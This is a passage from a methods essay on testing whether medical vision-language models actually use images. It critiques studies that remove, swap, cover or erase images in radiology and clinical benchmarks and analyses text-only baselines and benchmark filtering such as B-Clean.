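To show how a model interprets the image alone, a test should remove the history but keep the image and the question. Pokrywka and colleagues removed the question text from Polish exam items, leaving the image and the answer options, and most models did worse than they had without the image. Some of that loss may have occurred because the models weren't given the question.

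If a model reads a film correctly when given only the film but answers wrongly when it also has the history, misreading is not the problem. In ModaLens, misreading probably explains part of the drop in accuracy when the film is added to the report. MedGemma-27B read pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) best from the film, with a balanced accuracy of 0.740, compared with 0.911 from the report alone and 0.833 from both. This is roughly what one would expect if a mediocre reading of the film weakened a good reading of the report, although the answer key exaggerates the drop because it was derived from the reports.

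The next step is to replace the image with a radiologist's written description of it. If the model then answers correctly, the image contained the necessary evidence and the model failed to extract it. But if the image misleads the radiologist into taking the skin fold for the edge of the lung, the radiologist will describe a collapsed lung and the model will still be wrong.

Radiologists ran versions of this test when GPT-4 first accepted images. *ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2024) used 106 quiz cases from the journal *Skeletal Radiology*. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 43% of cases when it received the history and the written findings. GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, scored 8% when it received the history and the images. A radiology resident scored 41% and a board-certified radiologist scored 53%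 from the same history and images. The images were evidently informative to trained readers, so the problem was how GPT-4V read them.

That study has two limitations as a model for later ones. The written findings came from the journal's answer section, whose writers knew the diagnosis and may have chosen their words accordingly. The study also didn't test GPT-4V on the history alone, so it is unclear whether the images lowered its score or just failed to raise it.

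*Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT's diagnostic performance with radiologists* avoided the first limitation by using 150 MRI reports that radiologists had written before patients had brain tumours removed, and it checked GPT-4's answers against the pathologist's diagnosis. GPT-4 was right in 73% of cases overall, but in 80% when a neuroradiologist had written the report and 60% when a general radiologist had, so the score reflects the writer as well as the model. In *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4V*, Schramm, Preis and colleagues compared seven combinations of image, annotation, history and written description on 30 difficult brain MRI cases, and also concluded that the written description played a critical role.

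These models are all long out of date, but the method is still useful. Whoever writes the findings should see only the image, not the history or the answer, and should describe its features without naming a diagnosis.

### Disturbance by any image

To test whether any image lowers the model's score, the evaluator keeps the text and adds an image unrelated to the question. If the score falls about as far as it does with the real image, the real image's content is probably not the cause.

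If the unrelated image is a photograph of a cat, a model may answer No only because the image is unsuitable, whereas it may use another patient's radiograph as evidence. One solution is to use a medical image of a different part of the body and state in the prompt that it belongs to someone else. The evaluator should then add an irrelevant sentence of the same length as that statement to the text-only prompt, so that the two conditions differ only in the image.

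Results from Xun and colleagues hint that images can disturb some models' answers. They ran 20 models with and without the images on 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. For Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, adding the image changed 8.3% of answers from wrong to right and 8.0% from right to wrong. Medical models as a group scored no better than chance on questions whose answer options were pictures, and Xun and colleagues infer that the changes in their other answers came from habits of answering from the text rather than from reading the images. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce these changes. Repeating each condition and adding one with an unrelated image would help distinguish disturbance by the image from run-to-run variation.

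### An answer key taken from text

If the answer key came from a report, radiologists who have not seen the report should read the images again. The evaluator can then rescore the model's existing answers.

The radiologists don't have to read every image. If a model gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question with and without the image, it is either right both times or wrong both times, whichever answer is correct. Only the cases in which the answer changed can therefore affect the image gain in plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy also requires an estimate of how many findings are present overall, but a random sample of the other cases is enough for that. Mixing in that sample also keeps the radiologists from assuming that every case is disputed.

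Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tried two easier substitutes, but neither settles the question. The first was a set of labels that a radiologist had assigned by hand after reading the reports, not the images. These agreed with the software's labels 94% of the time, though the radiologist rejected almost a quarter of the findings that the software had marked as present. The radiologist's labels can therefore correct the software's mistakes, but they can't add findings that the reports omitted.

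The second substitute was a conventional X-ray classifier. It marked atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, as present on 92% of the films, compared with about 22% in the reports, so it is hard to treat as an authority on what the films show. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent expert reading of the images, so it remains unknown how much of the 0.053 loss comes from the answer key.

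A fresh reading shows what experts see in the image, which is the right standard for a question like "Does this film show a pneumothorax?" It is not enough for a question about what disease the patient has, because the experts may be wrong in the same way as the model.

### When the text misleads

A model can also go wrong by relying on the text instead of a good image. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo and colleagues tested this by creating conflicts between text and image in their 1,000 balanced chest X-ray cases. The task was to classify the film as normal or abnormal. In one condition they replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite label, and in the other they replaced the film instead.

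| Model | Own text and film | Text alone | Opposite text | Opposite film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 78% | 20% | 78% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 81% | 28% | 72% |

The scoring always used the original label, so the model followed the text if it scored low with the opposite text or high with the opposite film.

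Comparison with the text-only column shows how little the films mattered. GPT-5 classified 83% of the replacement texts correctly without the film, so it would have scored 17% against the film's label if it had ignored the film. It scored 18%, even though it could get some information from the films, as its 67% score from the film alone shows. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 scored 50% from the film alone, so they had no useful information from it to weigh against the text.

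MedGemma is the exception. By the same calculation it should have scored 19% with the opposite text, but it scored 28%, and replacing the film lowered its score by four points. It is also the only model in the table whose accuracy fell when it received its own film in addition to the text. So the model with the negative image gain was also the one that used the image most, although the gain alone might suggest the opposite.

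Restrepo and colleagues report that contradictory text overturned between about a third and two-thirds of correct answers, but the accuracies they report imply a higher figure for the best models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, so it must have lost at least 65 of every 83 correct answers, or 78%. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

It is less clear whether the models were wrong to follow the text. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text as the patient's clinical history in some places and as the radiology report in others, and the labels were derived from reports. If the text included the radiologist's findings, replacing it also replaced the source of the labels. A doctor who received a film and a report that contradicted each other would suspect a mix-up, but the models could answer only Yes or No. The experiment does show that text can almost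 completely outweigh a film that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could partly read.

Not all text influenced the models equally. Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five invented earlier reports, most of them about other parts of the body, such as a knee or the brain. Each pointed away from the correct answer, so an abnormal film came with normal reports. With all five, LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66% and MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%, but GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. The strongest models therefore seem to distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text, and to rely on relevant text more than on the film.

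The method comes from the same group's earlier paper, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), which swapped texts and images for six open models. It used 10,000 chest radiographs and 2,000 images of the back of the eye to be checked for glaucoma. Swapping the text often pushed accuracy well below chance, while swapping the image usually had little effect. The models also tended to be confident in their wrong answers after a text swap, so a hospital could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

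In ModaLens, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues replaced the film with one from another study, usually of the same patient. MedGemma-27B changed its answer 20.9% of the time without the report and 4.3% of the time with it. When they then rewrote only the report's sentences about the finding in question to state the opposite, the model's agreement with the original label dropped from 93% to 4%. Warning the model that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image barely increased its response to a new film.

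As they point out, relying on an accurate report may be rational, since a report is an expert reading. Relying on their rewritten sentences is harder to excuse, because the model still had the film, which contradicted them. But this model read the films poorly, so giving them little weight was arguably sensible even then.

### Mercor's heart attack and rash

Two cases from Mercor, a company that sells medical datasets for testing AI models, illustrate the idea of misleading text. In *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack*, Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) ran six leading models five times on each case. They present the cases as examples from Mercor's harder version of MedXpertQA-MM, and their article ends with an invitation to buy such data. The cases were selected, so they can't show how often the problem occurs.

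In the first case, a 56-year-old man has discomfort in his upper abdomen after eating spicy ceviche. His vital signs and blood tests are normal, and so is his electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In all 30 runs, the models treated the case as a cardiac emergency, usually after describing abnormalities that were not on the ECG.

Sinha and colleagues blame the history, because pain in the upper abdomen can be a sign of heart disease. But they report no runs with the ECG alone, so the models may misread this tracing whatever the history. The spicy lunch and normal blood tests point towards indigestion at least as strongly as towards the heart. The tracing itself might be misleading, since some healthy people's ECGs have a raised segment that doctors can mistake for a heart attack. Testing the models on the ECG without the history, and on the history with a different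 normal ECG, would help separate these explanations.

Sinha and colleagues ran the missing condition for the second case, in which a 12-year-old wrestler has a rash, tiredness and sore muscles after a trip to a rural area that included hiking. The answer key lists cephalexin, for a skin infection following an insect bite. With the history included, every model recommended doxycycline, the treatment for Lyme disease, in every run. With only the photograph and question, the models chose cephalexin in 21 of 30 runs.

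This is good evidence that the history changed the answer and that most of the models could connect the photograph with the expected diagnosis. However, four of the six models switched in every run and produced 20 of the 21 correct runs, so the result is closer to four models out of six on one photograph than to 21 independent successes out of 30.

The text also may not have misled them. Hiking, tiredness and muscle pain are real evidence for Lyme disease, and many Lyme rashes lack the well-known bull's-eye pattern. Sinha and colleagues support the answer key by describing the rash and mention no test result or follow-up. If the boy did have Lyme disease, the same 21 runs would instead be an example of the history correcting a misleading photograph.

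### The missing evidence on misleading images

No published study appears to have shown that particular images on a medical benchmark mislead both experts and models. Such a study would need experts who answered the same questions with and without the images, and an answer key that did not depend on either. The closest studies lack at least one of these.

Xun and colleagues identified questions that models answered correctly only without the image, which they call image-induced errors. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families made such errors on less than 6% of the 2,579 questions, and answered 22–28% correctly only with the image. Misleading images could therefore account for at most about 155 of each model's errors on this benchmark, and some of those are probably due to random variation. Doctors did not reread the disputed questions.

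Only one of the 20 models, Hulu-Med 14B, did worse overall with the images. Adding them changed about 250 of its answers (9.7%) from right to wrong and about 224 (8.7%) from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives a χ² of about 1.4, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so even this drop could be due to chance.

The older radiology studies don't show whether the image itself misleads. Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, found no advantage for the image-reading model on questions from Japan's radiology board examination. They excluded every question on which their panel of radiologists did not agree unanimously. This made the answer key more reliable, but it also removed many of the images most likely to mislead an expert.

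*Advancing medical imaging with language models* reports an early test in which GPT-4V's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 30% of 80 difficult hospital cases with the images and 32% without them. That difference of about two cases is too small to establish that the images did harm. Images helped in another early test, where GPT-4V outperformed the text-only GPT-4 on 207 radiology cases with 1,312 images, according to *Integrating Text and Image Analysis*.

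The leprosy question from the NEJM quiz may be the most promising single candidate, because its photograph may have misled both GPT-4V and most of the people who took the quiz. But those people may have answered wrongly because they didn't know how common leprosy is in Pakistan. Giving one group of dermatologists only the text, and another group both the text and the photograph, would show which explanation is right.

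## Swapping and covering images to see whether answers follow them

As the case of the tall young smoker showed, a model can read a film correctly and still give the same answer without it. Swapping in a film with different findings is a better test, because a model that uses the film should then change its answer.

Changing the image also avoids the refusals and constant answers that make text-only accuracy hard to interpret. After a swap, the model still receives a medical image of the usual kind, so it isn't responding to a missing image.

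In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, three models answered the 94 questions from 2025 with the right images, with no images, and with images from another question. These are their correct answers:

| Model | Right images | No images | Another question's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 72 | 65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 73 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 76 | 71 |

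All three models did worse with the wrong images than with none. Claude Opus 4.5's drop suggests that it does not ignore the images, despite its slightly negative image gain. But a loss of four or five answers could be variation between runs, so only Gemini 3 Pro's loss of 18 is convincing. Some of the wrong images were also easy to recognise as wrong, since an image taken from another question may show a different part of the body.

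### Why the new image needs a known answer

Several studies swap images at random and count how often the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with yes-or-no questions about whether a finding was present on a chest X-ray. Showing another patient's X-ray changed 30.8% of MedGemma-4B's answers and 19.6% of MedGemma-27B's. They treat a low rate as a sign that the model ignores the image.

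But the correct answer often stays the same after a random swap. If a share *p* of the films show a finding, the probability that exactly one of two randomly chosen films shows it is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a finding on 10% of films, a perfect reader would therefore change only 18% of its answers, fewer than either of these models did. The figures can't be interpreted without knowing what the new films show.

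A similar problem affects the share of answers that stay the same. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on yes-or-no questions from three radiology benchmarks. When they replaced each image with a random one from the same benchmark, the models repeated 61.9% of their answers. About half of the answers would have matched even if the two sets were unrelated, given how often the models answered Yes in each condition.

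More worryingly, the models gave their chosen answer an average probability of 0.90 with a random image, compared with 0.87 with the right image and 0.79 with no image. High confidence therefore doesn't show that the model has the right patient's image.

### Two swaps with known answers

The audit by Lotfinia and colleagues has 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs, of which 1,852 ask whether a finding is present. For each of these 1,852, they used the label to choose two replacement films from other patients. If the original film has a pneumothorax, for example, the same-label swap replaces it with another film that has one, so the correct answer stays the same. The opposite-label swap replaces it with a film that doesn't, so the correct answer changes.

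They tested eight systems. Five were the vision-language models that they also tested with noise and the cat. Two were language models that received only the question, and the last was a conventional classifier, built on an image encoder called RAD-DINO, that received only the film. Three rates summarise the swaps, all calculated on the questions that a system answered correctly with the original film:

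- The unrelated-image answer rate is the share of correct answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate is the share of correct answers that change after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium is the opposite-label flip rate minus the share of correct answers that change after the same-label swap.

Qwen3-VL-32B has an unrelated-image answer rate of 74.3%, so it changed 25.7% of its correct answers when given a new film with the same label. It changed 48.4% when the new film had the opposite label. Its premium is the difference, 22.7 points. Without the subtraction, an evaluator would attribute the full 48.4% to the changed finding, even though the model changes many answers when given any new film.

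| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

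Gemma-4-26B's premium is slightly smaller than the difference between its two rates because the premium is calculated only from questions the model answered under both swaps.

The premium is really a measure of accuracy on the new films. A changed answer is correct after the opposite-label swap, and an unchanged answer is correct after the same-label swap. Since every question has one new film with each label, the premium equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 points, and so

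balanced accuracy on the new films = (100 + premium) ÷ 2

For Qwen3-VL-32B, this is about 61%, close to its 62.3% balanced accuracy on the original films. The model uses the films but reads them poorly, so some of the answers that stayed the same after the opposite-label swap may be misreadings of the new film rather than signs that the model ignored it.

Ordinary balanced accuracy gives much the same result here because the question set includes films with and without most findings. The swap is more useful on a benchmark that lacks this balance. It pairs every question with one film that shows the finding and one that doesn't, so a model can't raise its score by answering according to how common each finding is.

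The averages don't show how much the results differ between findings. After the opposite-label swap, the four systems with clearly positive premiums changed 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. Three of the four changed only 2–6% of their correct answers about atelectasis, probably because they give nearly the same answer to every question about it.

### The three groups

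Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems into three groups, using a rule they set before running the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if the 95% confidence interval for its premium lies above zero. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and the classifier met this criterion. The classifier's lead may be somewhat inflated because its training images included most of the replacement films.

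A system "ignores the image" if none of its correct answers change under either swap. This group includes the two text-only models, which take no image input, and LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers Yes.

Mistral-Small-4-119B is the only "unstable" system. The name is a little misleading, since it kept about 85% of its correct answers under either swap and answered No to more than 90% of the questions. It differs from the other systems because its few changes had no clear relation to the label; the confidence interval for its premium runs from −1.0 to 3.9 points. Under a random swap, those changes would have counted as evidence that it uses the image. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a set of radiographs from another hospital.

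### Why a text-only model scored 91.8%

In 452 of the questions, the finding asked about is present. MedGemma-27B answered 91.8% of these correctly without the films. On the questions both models answered, it scored 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, which had the films. MedGemma-27B scored this well because it answered Yes to 92.6% of all the questions about findings.

With the same habit, MedGemma-27B scored only 46.4% on 1,400 other questions, of which 650 have the correct answer Yes and 750 No. Always answering No would have scored 53.6%. Over all 2,548 questions, MedGemma-27B scored 55.3%, still ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, although both had the films.

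For a fairer comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the image. Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B 61.0%, MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4% and the text-only MedGemma-27B 53.0%. On the questions both models answered, Gemma-4-26B was 10.4 points ahead of the text-only model. All the systems that use the image therefore do better than text alone on questions that need it, but not by much.

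Their advantage comes from the questions about findings. On the other 576 questions, which are about whether a sentence from a report matches the film, neither Gemma-4-26B nor Qwen3-VL-32B had a significantly higher balanced accuracy than the text-only model. Evidence that a model uses the film for one kind of question doesn't show that it uses the film for another.

### Making a wrong option right

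A multiple-choice question has no opposite label, but an evaluator can choose a new image that makes one of the wrong options correct. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in the fifth stress test in *The Illusion of Readiness*, after the four described earlier. They took 40 NEJM questions whose answers are closely tied to visible features and replaced each image with one that fits a wrong option, leaving the question and options unchanged.

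| Model | Original image | New image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the distractor as the new correct answer, and their worked examples mark it that way. GPT-5's score of 51.7% therefore means that it chose the diagnosis matching the new image about half the time. Under the old answer key, the same score would mean that GPT-5 kept the original diagnosis about half the time, even though the image no longer showed it.

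That result is strong evidence that GPT-5 did not rely on the text alone. If it had ignored the images, it would have kept giving the original diagnosis on about 83% of the questions and scored at most about 17% under the new key.

Gu and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that the models have learned to associate particular images with particular answers and can't reliably interpret a new one. Memorization could explain part of the fall, since the journal published the original images with their answers. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also be harder to read. They found candidates through an image search and checked each by hand, but don't report how often doctors could reach the intended diagnosis from the new images.

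Their examples include three questions with three new images each. GPT-5 gave the intended new diagnosis for five of the nine images, repeated the original diagnosis for two, and chose a different wrong option for the other two. One new image was supposed to show a cerebral aneurysm, but all five models answered Paget disease. They may all have misread it, or it may be a poor example of an aneurysm. Either way, the new image changed their answers, since all five had correctly answered Chiari I malformation with the original.

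Accuracy under the new key doesn't distinguish a model that keeps giving the old answer from one that uses the new image but misreads it. Evaluators should therefore publish how often the model chose the new answer, the old answer and any other option. All the scores in the table are multiples of 1/120, so each question probably contributed three replies, but the sample is still only 40 questions.

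### Higher accuracy with less sensitivity to the image

Training can raise a model's score without making it better at reading images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested this with three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no extra medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, one on medical questions without images and the other on medical questions with images.

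Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA (microscope images), PMC-VQA, and the radiology sets SLAKE and VQA-RAD. It answered each question with the real image, with a uniform grey picture, and with a random image from the same benchmark. The last column of the table gives image sensitivity, Zafar and colleagues' term for the share of answers that differ between the real and the random image.

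| Version | Real image | Grey picture | Random image | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

Training on image questions raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% and lowered image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8%. The gain in accuracy is only nine answers out of 400. By McNemar's test, it would be significant only if the trained and untrained versions differed in correctness on about 20 questions or fewer, and they probably differed on more. The drop in sensitivity is 34 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

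Zafar and colleagues conclude that 60.2% of the trained model's answers ignored the image. This conclusion is too strong, because their random images were not matched by label and the same answer may have been correct for both images. Their figures also imply that about half of the fall in sensitivity to the image came from questions on which the untrained model had switched between two wrong answers. Fewer switches of that kind need not mean that the model uses the evidence less.

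VQA-RAD illustrates the difficulty. The version trained on image questions changed 29% of its answers when the image changed, and the untrained version changed 43%. But random images lowered the trained version's accuracy by 17 points, and the untrained version's by only 9. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, the real image helped the trained version on 23% of questions and harmed it on 6%, while it helped the untrained version on 26% and harmed it on 17%.

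The best evidence for their argument comes from PMC-VQA, which also supplied the training questions that came with images. After that training, accuracy rose from 29% to 48% with the grey picture, but only from 50% to 57% with the real image. The model evidently learned a good deal about how the text of PMC-VQA questions relates to their answers, much as the super-guesser did on ReXVQA.

In the paper's most striking and least certain result, the version trained on text questions scored 56% on PathVQA with the real images and 65% with random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the real images to 5 points better, so 100 questions are too few to establish that the real images lowered the score.

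### Covering the evidence

An evaluator can also hide only the part of the film that shows the finding, rather than replace the whole film. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for the 452 questions in which the finding is present, because radiologists had drawn a box around the evidence on each of those films. They covered the box with a black rectangle. As a control, they covered an equal area either in a far corner or at a matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest.

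The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed for the four systems that use the image.

| System | Marked region | Corner | Matched position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Covering the marked region had the largest effect on every system, so the location of the evidence matters. The size of the difference depends on the control. For Qwen3-VL-32B, covering the marked region changed answers about 8 points more often than covering the corner, but only 4 points more often than covering the matched, mirrored position. A rectangle over the lungs is more disruptive than one in an empty corner, even when it leaves the marked finding visible. But if a disease affects both lungs, the mirrored rectangle may also cover some of the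 evidence.

A small effect from covering the marked region does not prove that a system ignores the image. The classifier has no text to rely on and has the highest premium in the swap test, but covering the region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It must be using evidence outside the box. That evidence could be another patch of the same disease, since 176 of the 452 cases come from films with more than one box for the finding and the rectangle covered only one of them. It could also be something that often accompanies the disease, such as a tube.

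Even radiologists differ widely on this test. When the marked region was covered, one changed 38% of their correct answers and another changed 13%. The boxes that mark these regions are also imperfect. Two radiologists rated a sample of 120 boxes, and one judged that 58 accurately covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that 47 did.

Lotfinia and colleagues also compared the systems' confidence in correct answers that changed when the marked region was covered with their confidence in correct answers that didn't. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 82.3% in the answers that changed and 93.5% in the others, and the other three systems showed the same pattern. Lower confidence in the answers that changed is to be expected, because a borderline answer changes more easily, so the pattern doesn't mean that the models are more confident when they disregard the evidence.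 But it does rule out using high confidence as a sign that an answer depends on the marked region.

### Erasing the lesion

A black rectangle makes it obvious that part of the image is missing. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used editing software to replace lesions with plausible normal tissue. For each image, they also made a control version in which they applied the same edit elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The images include colonoscopy frames, breast ultrasounds, brain MRI scans and chest X-rays.

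Nine recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Gemini 4, answered correctly on 83–89% of the images that still contained the lesion. After the lesion was removed from 219 images, the models still reported the finding on 41–62% of them.

In 183 of these cases, the researchers also showed the models a uniform grey picture. None of the models reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. The edited images show that much of the rest of the picture was enough to produce the same answer. An evaluator who had tested only the grey picture could have wrongly concluded that the answers depended entirely on the visible lesion.

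To account for reactions to the editing itself, Gurram and colleagues took the rate at which a model denied the finding or declined to decide after the erasure and subtracted the rate after the control edit. A model that always gives the same answer or reacts the same way to both edits scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, so the lesion influenced their answers, but less than it should have.

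A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erasures and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted, the nine models reported the erased finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Some questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, so "yes" was correct if the image contained another one. In colonoscopy images, the models reported 27% of the erased polyps when the question mentioned polyps and 52% when it didn't, though the two kinds of question were about different images.

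Edited images can also be a poor guide to performance on real ones. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp. It told the frames with a polyp from those without no better than the original model did.

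### What else changes with the image

Besides the finding in question, two patients' films may differ in view, exposure, other diseases and medical devices. A model that detects only chest tubes, for example, would often change its answer about pneumothorax in the right direction and get a positive premium. The opposite-label swap can therefore show that an answer depends on something in the film that correlates with the label, but not that the model has detected the pneumothorax.

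Matching the films more closely reduces this problem. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 680 questions for which both replacement films had the same view as the original. On these questions, the systems that use the image had premiums of 16–34 points, compared with 23–42 on the full set. Differences in view may have contributed to the larger premiums on the full set, although the smaller set may also contain a different mix of findings.

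Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues usually swapped in another film of the same patient, choosing one with different labels where they could. This keeps the patient's build the same, but several findings may have changed between the examinations, so the researchers report separately the cases in which the label for the finding in question changed. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) instead uses software to find an image that looks similar but has a different correct answer. A close match makes the test harder, though two films that general-purpose software rates as similar may differ in ways that matter to a radiologist.

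The new film usually has a report-derived label too, and if that label is wrong, a model that reads the film correctly will seem not to have followed the swap. Lotfinia and colleagues had too few films whose label clearly ruled out pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), so they used films with an uncertain label as the replacements without oedema. Having a radiologist check the replacements before testing is worthwhile, since each one may affect the results for every model.

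Swaps are hardest to interpret when the question includes the patient's history. If a normal film replaces the tall young smoker's, pneumothorax may still be the most likely diagnosis, because a small one can be invisible on a radiograph. A model that keeps its answer could be ignoring the film or weighing it sensibly against the symptoms. Asking instead "Does this film show a pneumothorax?" removes most of the ambiguity.

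A model can also follow an image to a wrong answer, for example by mistaking a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. If it gets such a question right without the film and wrong with it, the evaluator can try several other patients' films with the same diagnosis and history. If the model then answers correctly, the original film was probably unusual, and experts should look at it. If the model fails on most of the new films too, it probably has trouble reading that disease or handling images generally.

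## Removing the questions that can be answered without the image

Finding a new image for every question takes work. A quicker response to a high text-only score is to delete the questions that models can answer from the text and to score the rest. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure of this kind, called B-Clean, for comparing a chosen group of models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model in the group on the whole benchmark without images.
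2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They skipped the third step and applied the others to three benchmarks, removing 74–77% of each benchmark's questions. The last three columns show accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

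| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first throughout, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues see the swap as a sign that answers based on text had inflated the original rankings. But the new order is fragile, because the two models are only about five answers apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and ten apart on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1's loss of an eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is a clearer change.

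Each model had answered all the questions left after cleaning wrongly without the images, so a model that ignored the images would probably do no better than chance on them. Scores of 67–73% on MMMU-Pro, where chance is about 25%, are therefore good evidence that all three models use the images there. The low scores on MicroVQA are much harder to interpret.

### How much of the removal is luck

The remaining questions are those that no model in the group answered correctly without the image, though Asadi and colleagues describe them as questions that no model could answer without it. A model can also be right by luck, so the removed questions may include some that were only guessed correctly.

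Suppose the text of a five-option question gives no clue to the answer. A random guesser gets it wrong 80% of the time, and three independent guessers all get it wrong 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time. B-Clean would therefore remove 48.8% of such questions by chance. It would remove 57.8% with four options and 87.5% with yes-or-no questions. With ten models guessing instead of three, it would remove 89% of the five-option questions.

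Losing questions to lucky guesses shrinks the benchmark without biasing the scores, because lucky guesses fall on easy and hard images alike. The published counts allow a rough estimate of the loss. Few questions would remain if the models' correct answers were unrelated to each other, and more would remain if the models knew the answers to as many of the same questions as their scores allow and guessed the rest.

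| Benchmark | Left if successes are unrelated | Left if models know the same questions | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 15% | 28% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 18% | 33% | 26% |
| MicroVQA | 21% | 34% | 23% |

On MMMU-Pro, the models mostly answered the same questions correctly from the text alone, but on MicroVQA their correct answers overlapped barely more than independent guesses would. The filter therefore probably removed many MicroVQA questions because a single model guessed correctly.

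Cleaning also discarded most of the evidence that the models use MicroVQA's images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly without the images and about 641 with them, so the images must have turned at least 185 wrong answers into right ones. Only about 37 of those questions are among the 240 that remain. The others, at least 148, disappeared because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image. Gemini-3-Pro lost at least 326 questions in the same way. (This assumes that the models answered alike in both runs with images.)

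### What the filter leaves behind

The bias comes from questions whose text points to a wrong option. Models rarely answer these correctly without the image, so nearly all of them survive. Here is an invented benchmark of 1,000 five-option questions, filtered with three models whose guesses are independent:

| The text points to | Questions | Text-only accuracy of each model | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
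| The right option | 500 | 70% | 14 |
| No option in particular | 300 | 20% | 154 |
| A wrong option | 200 | 5% | 171 |

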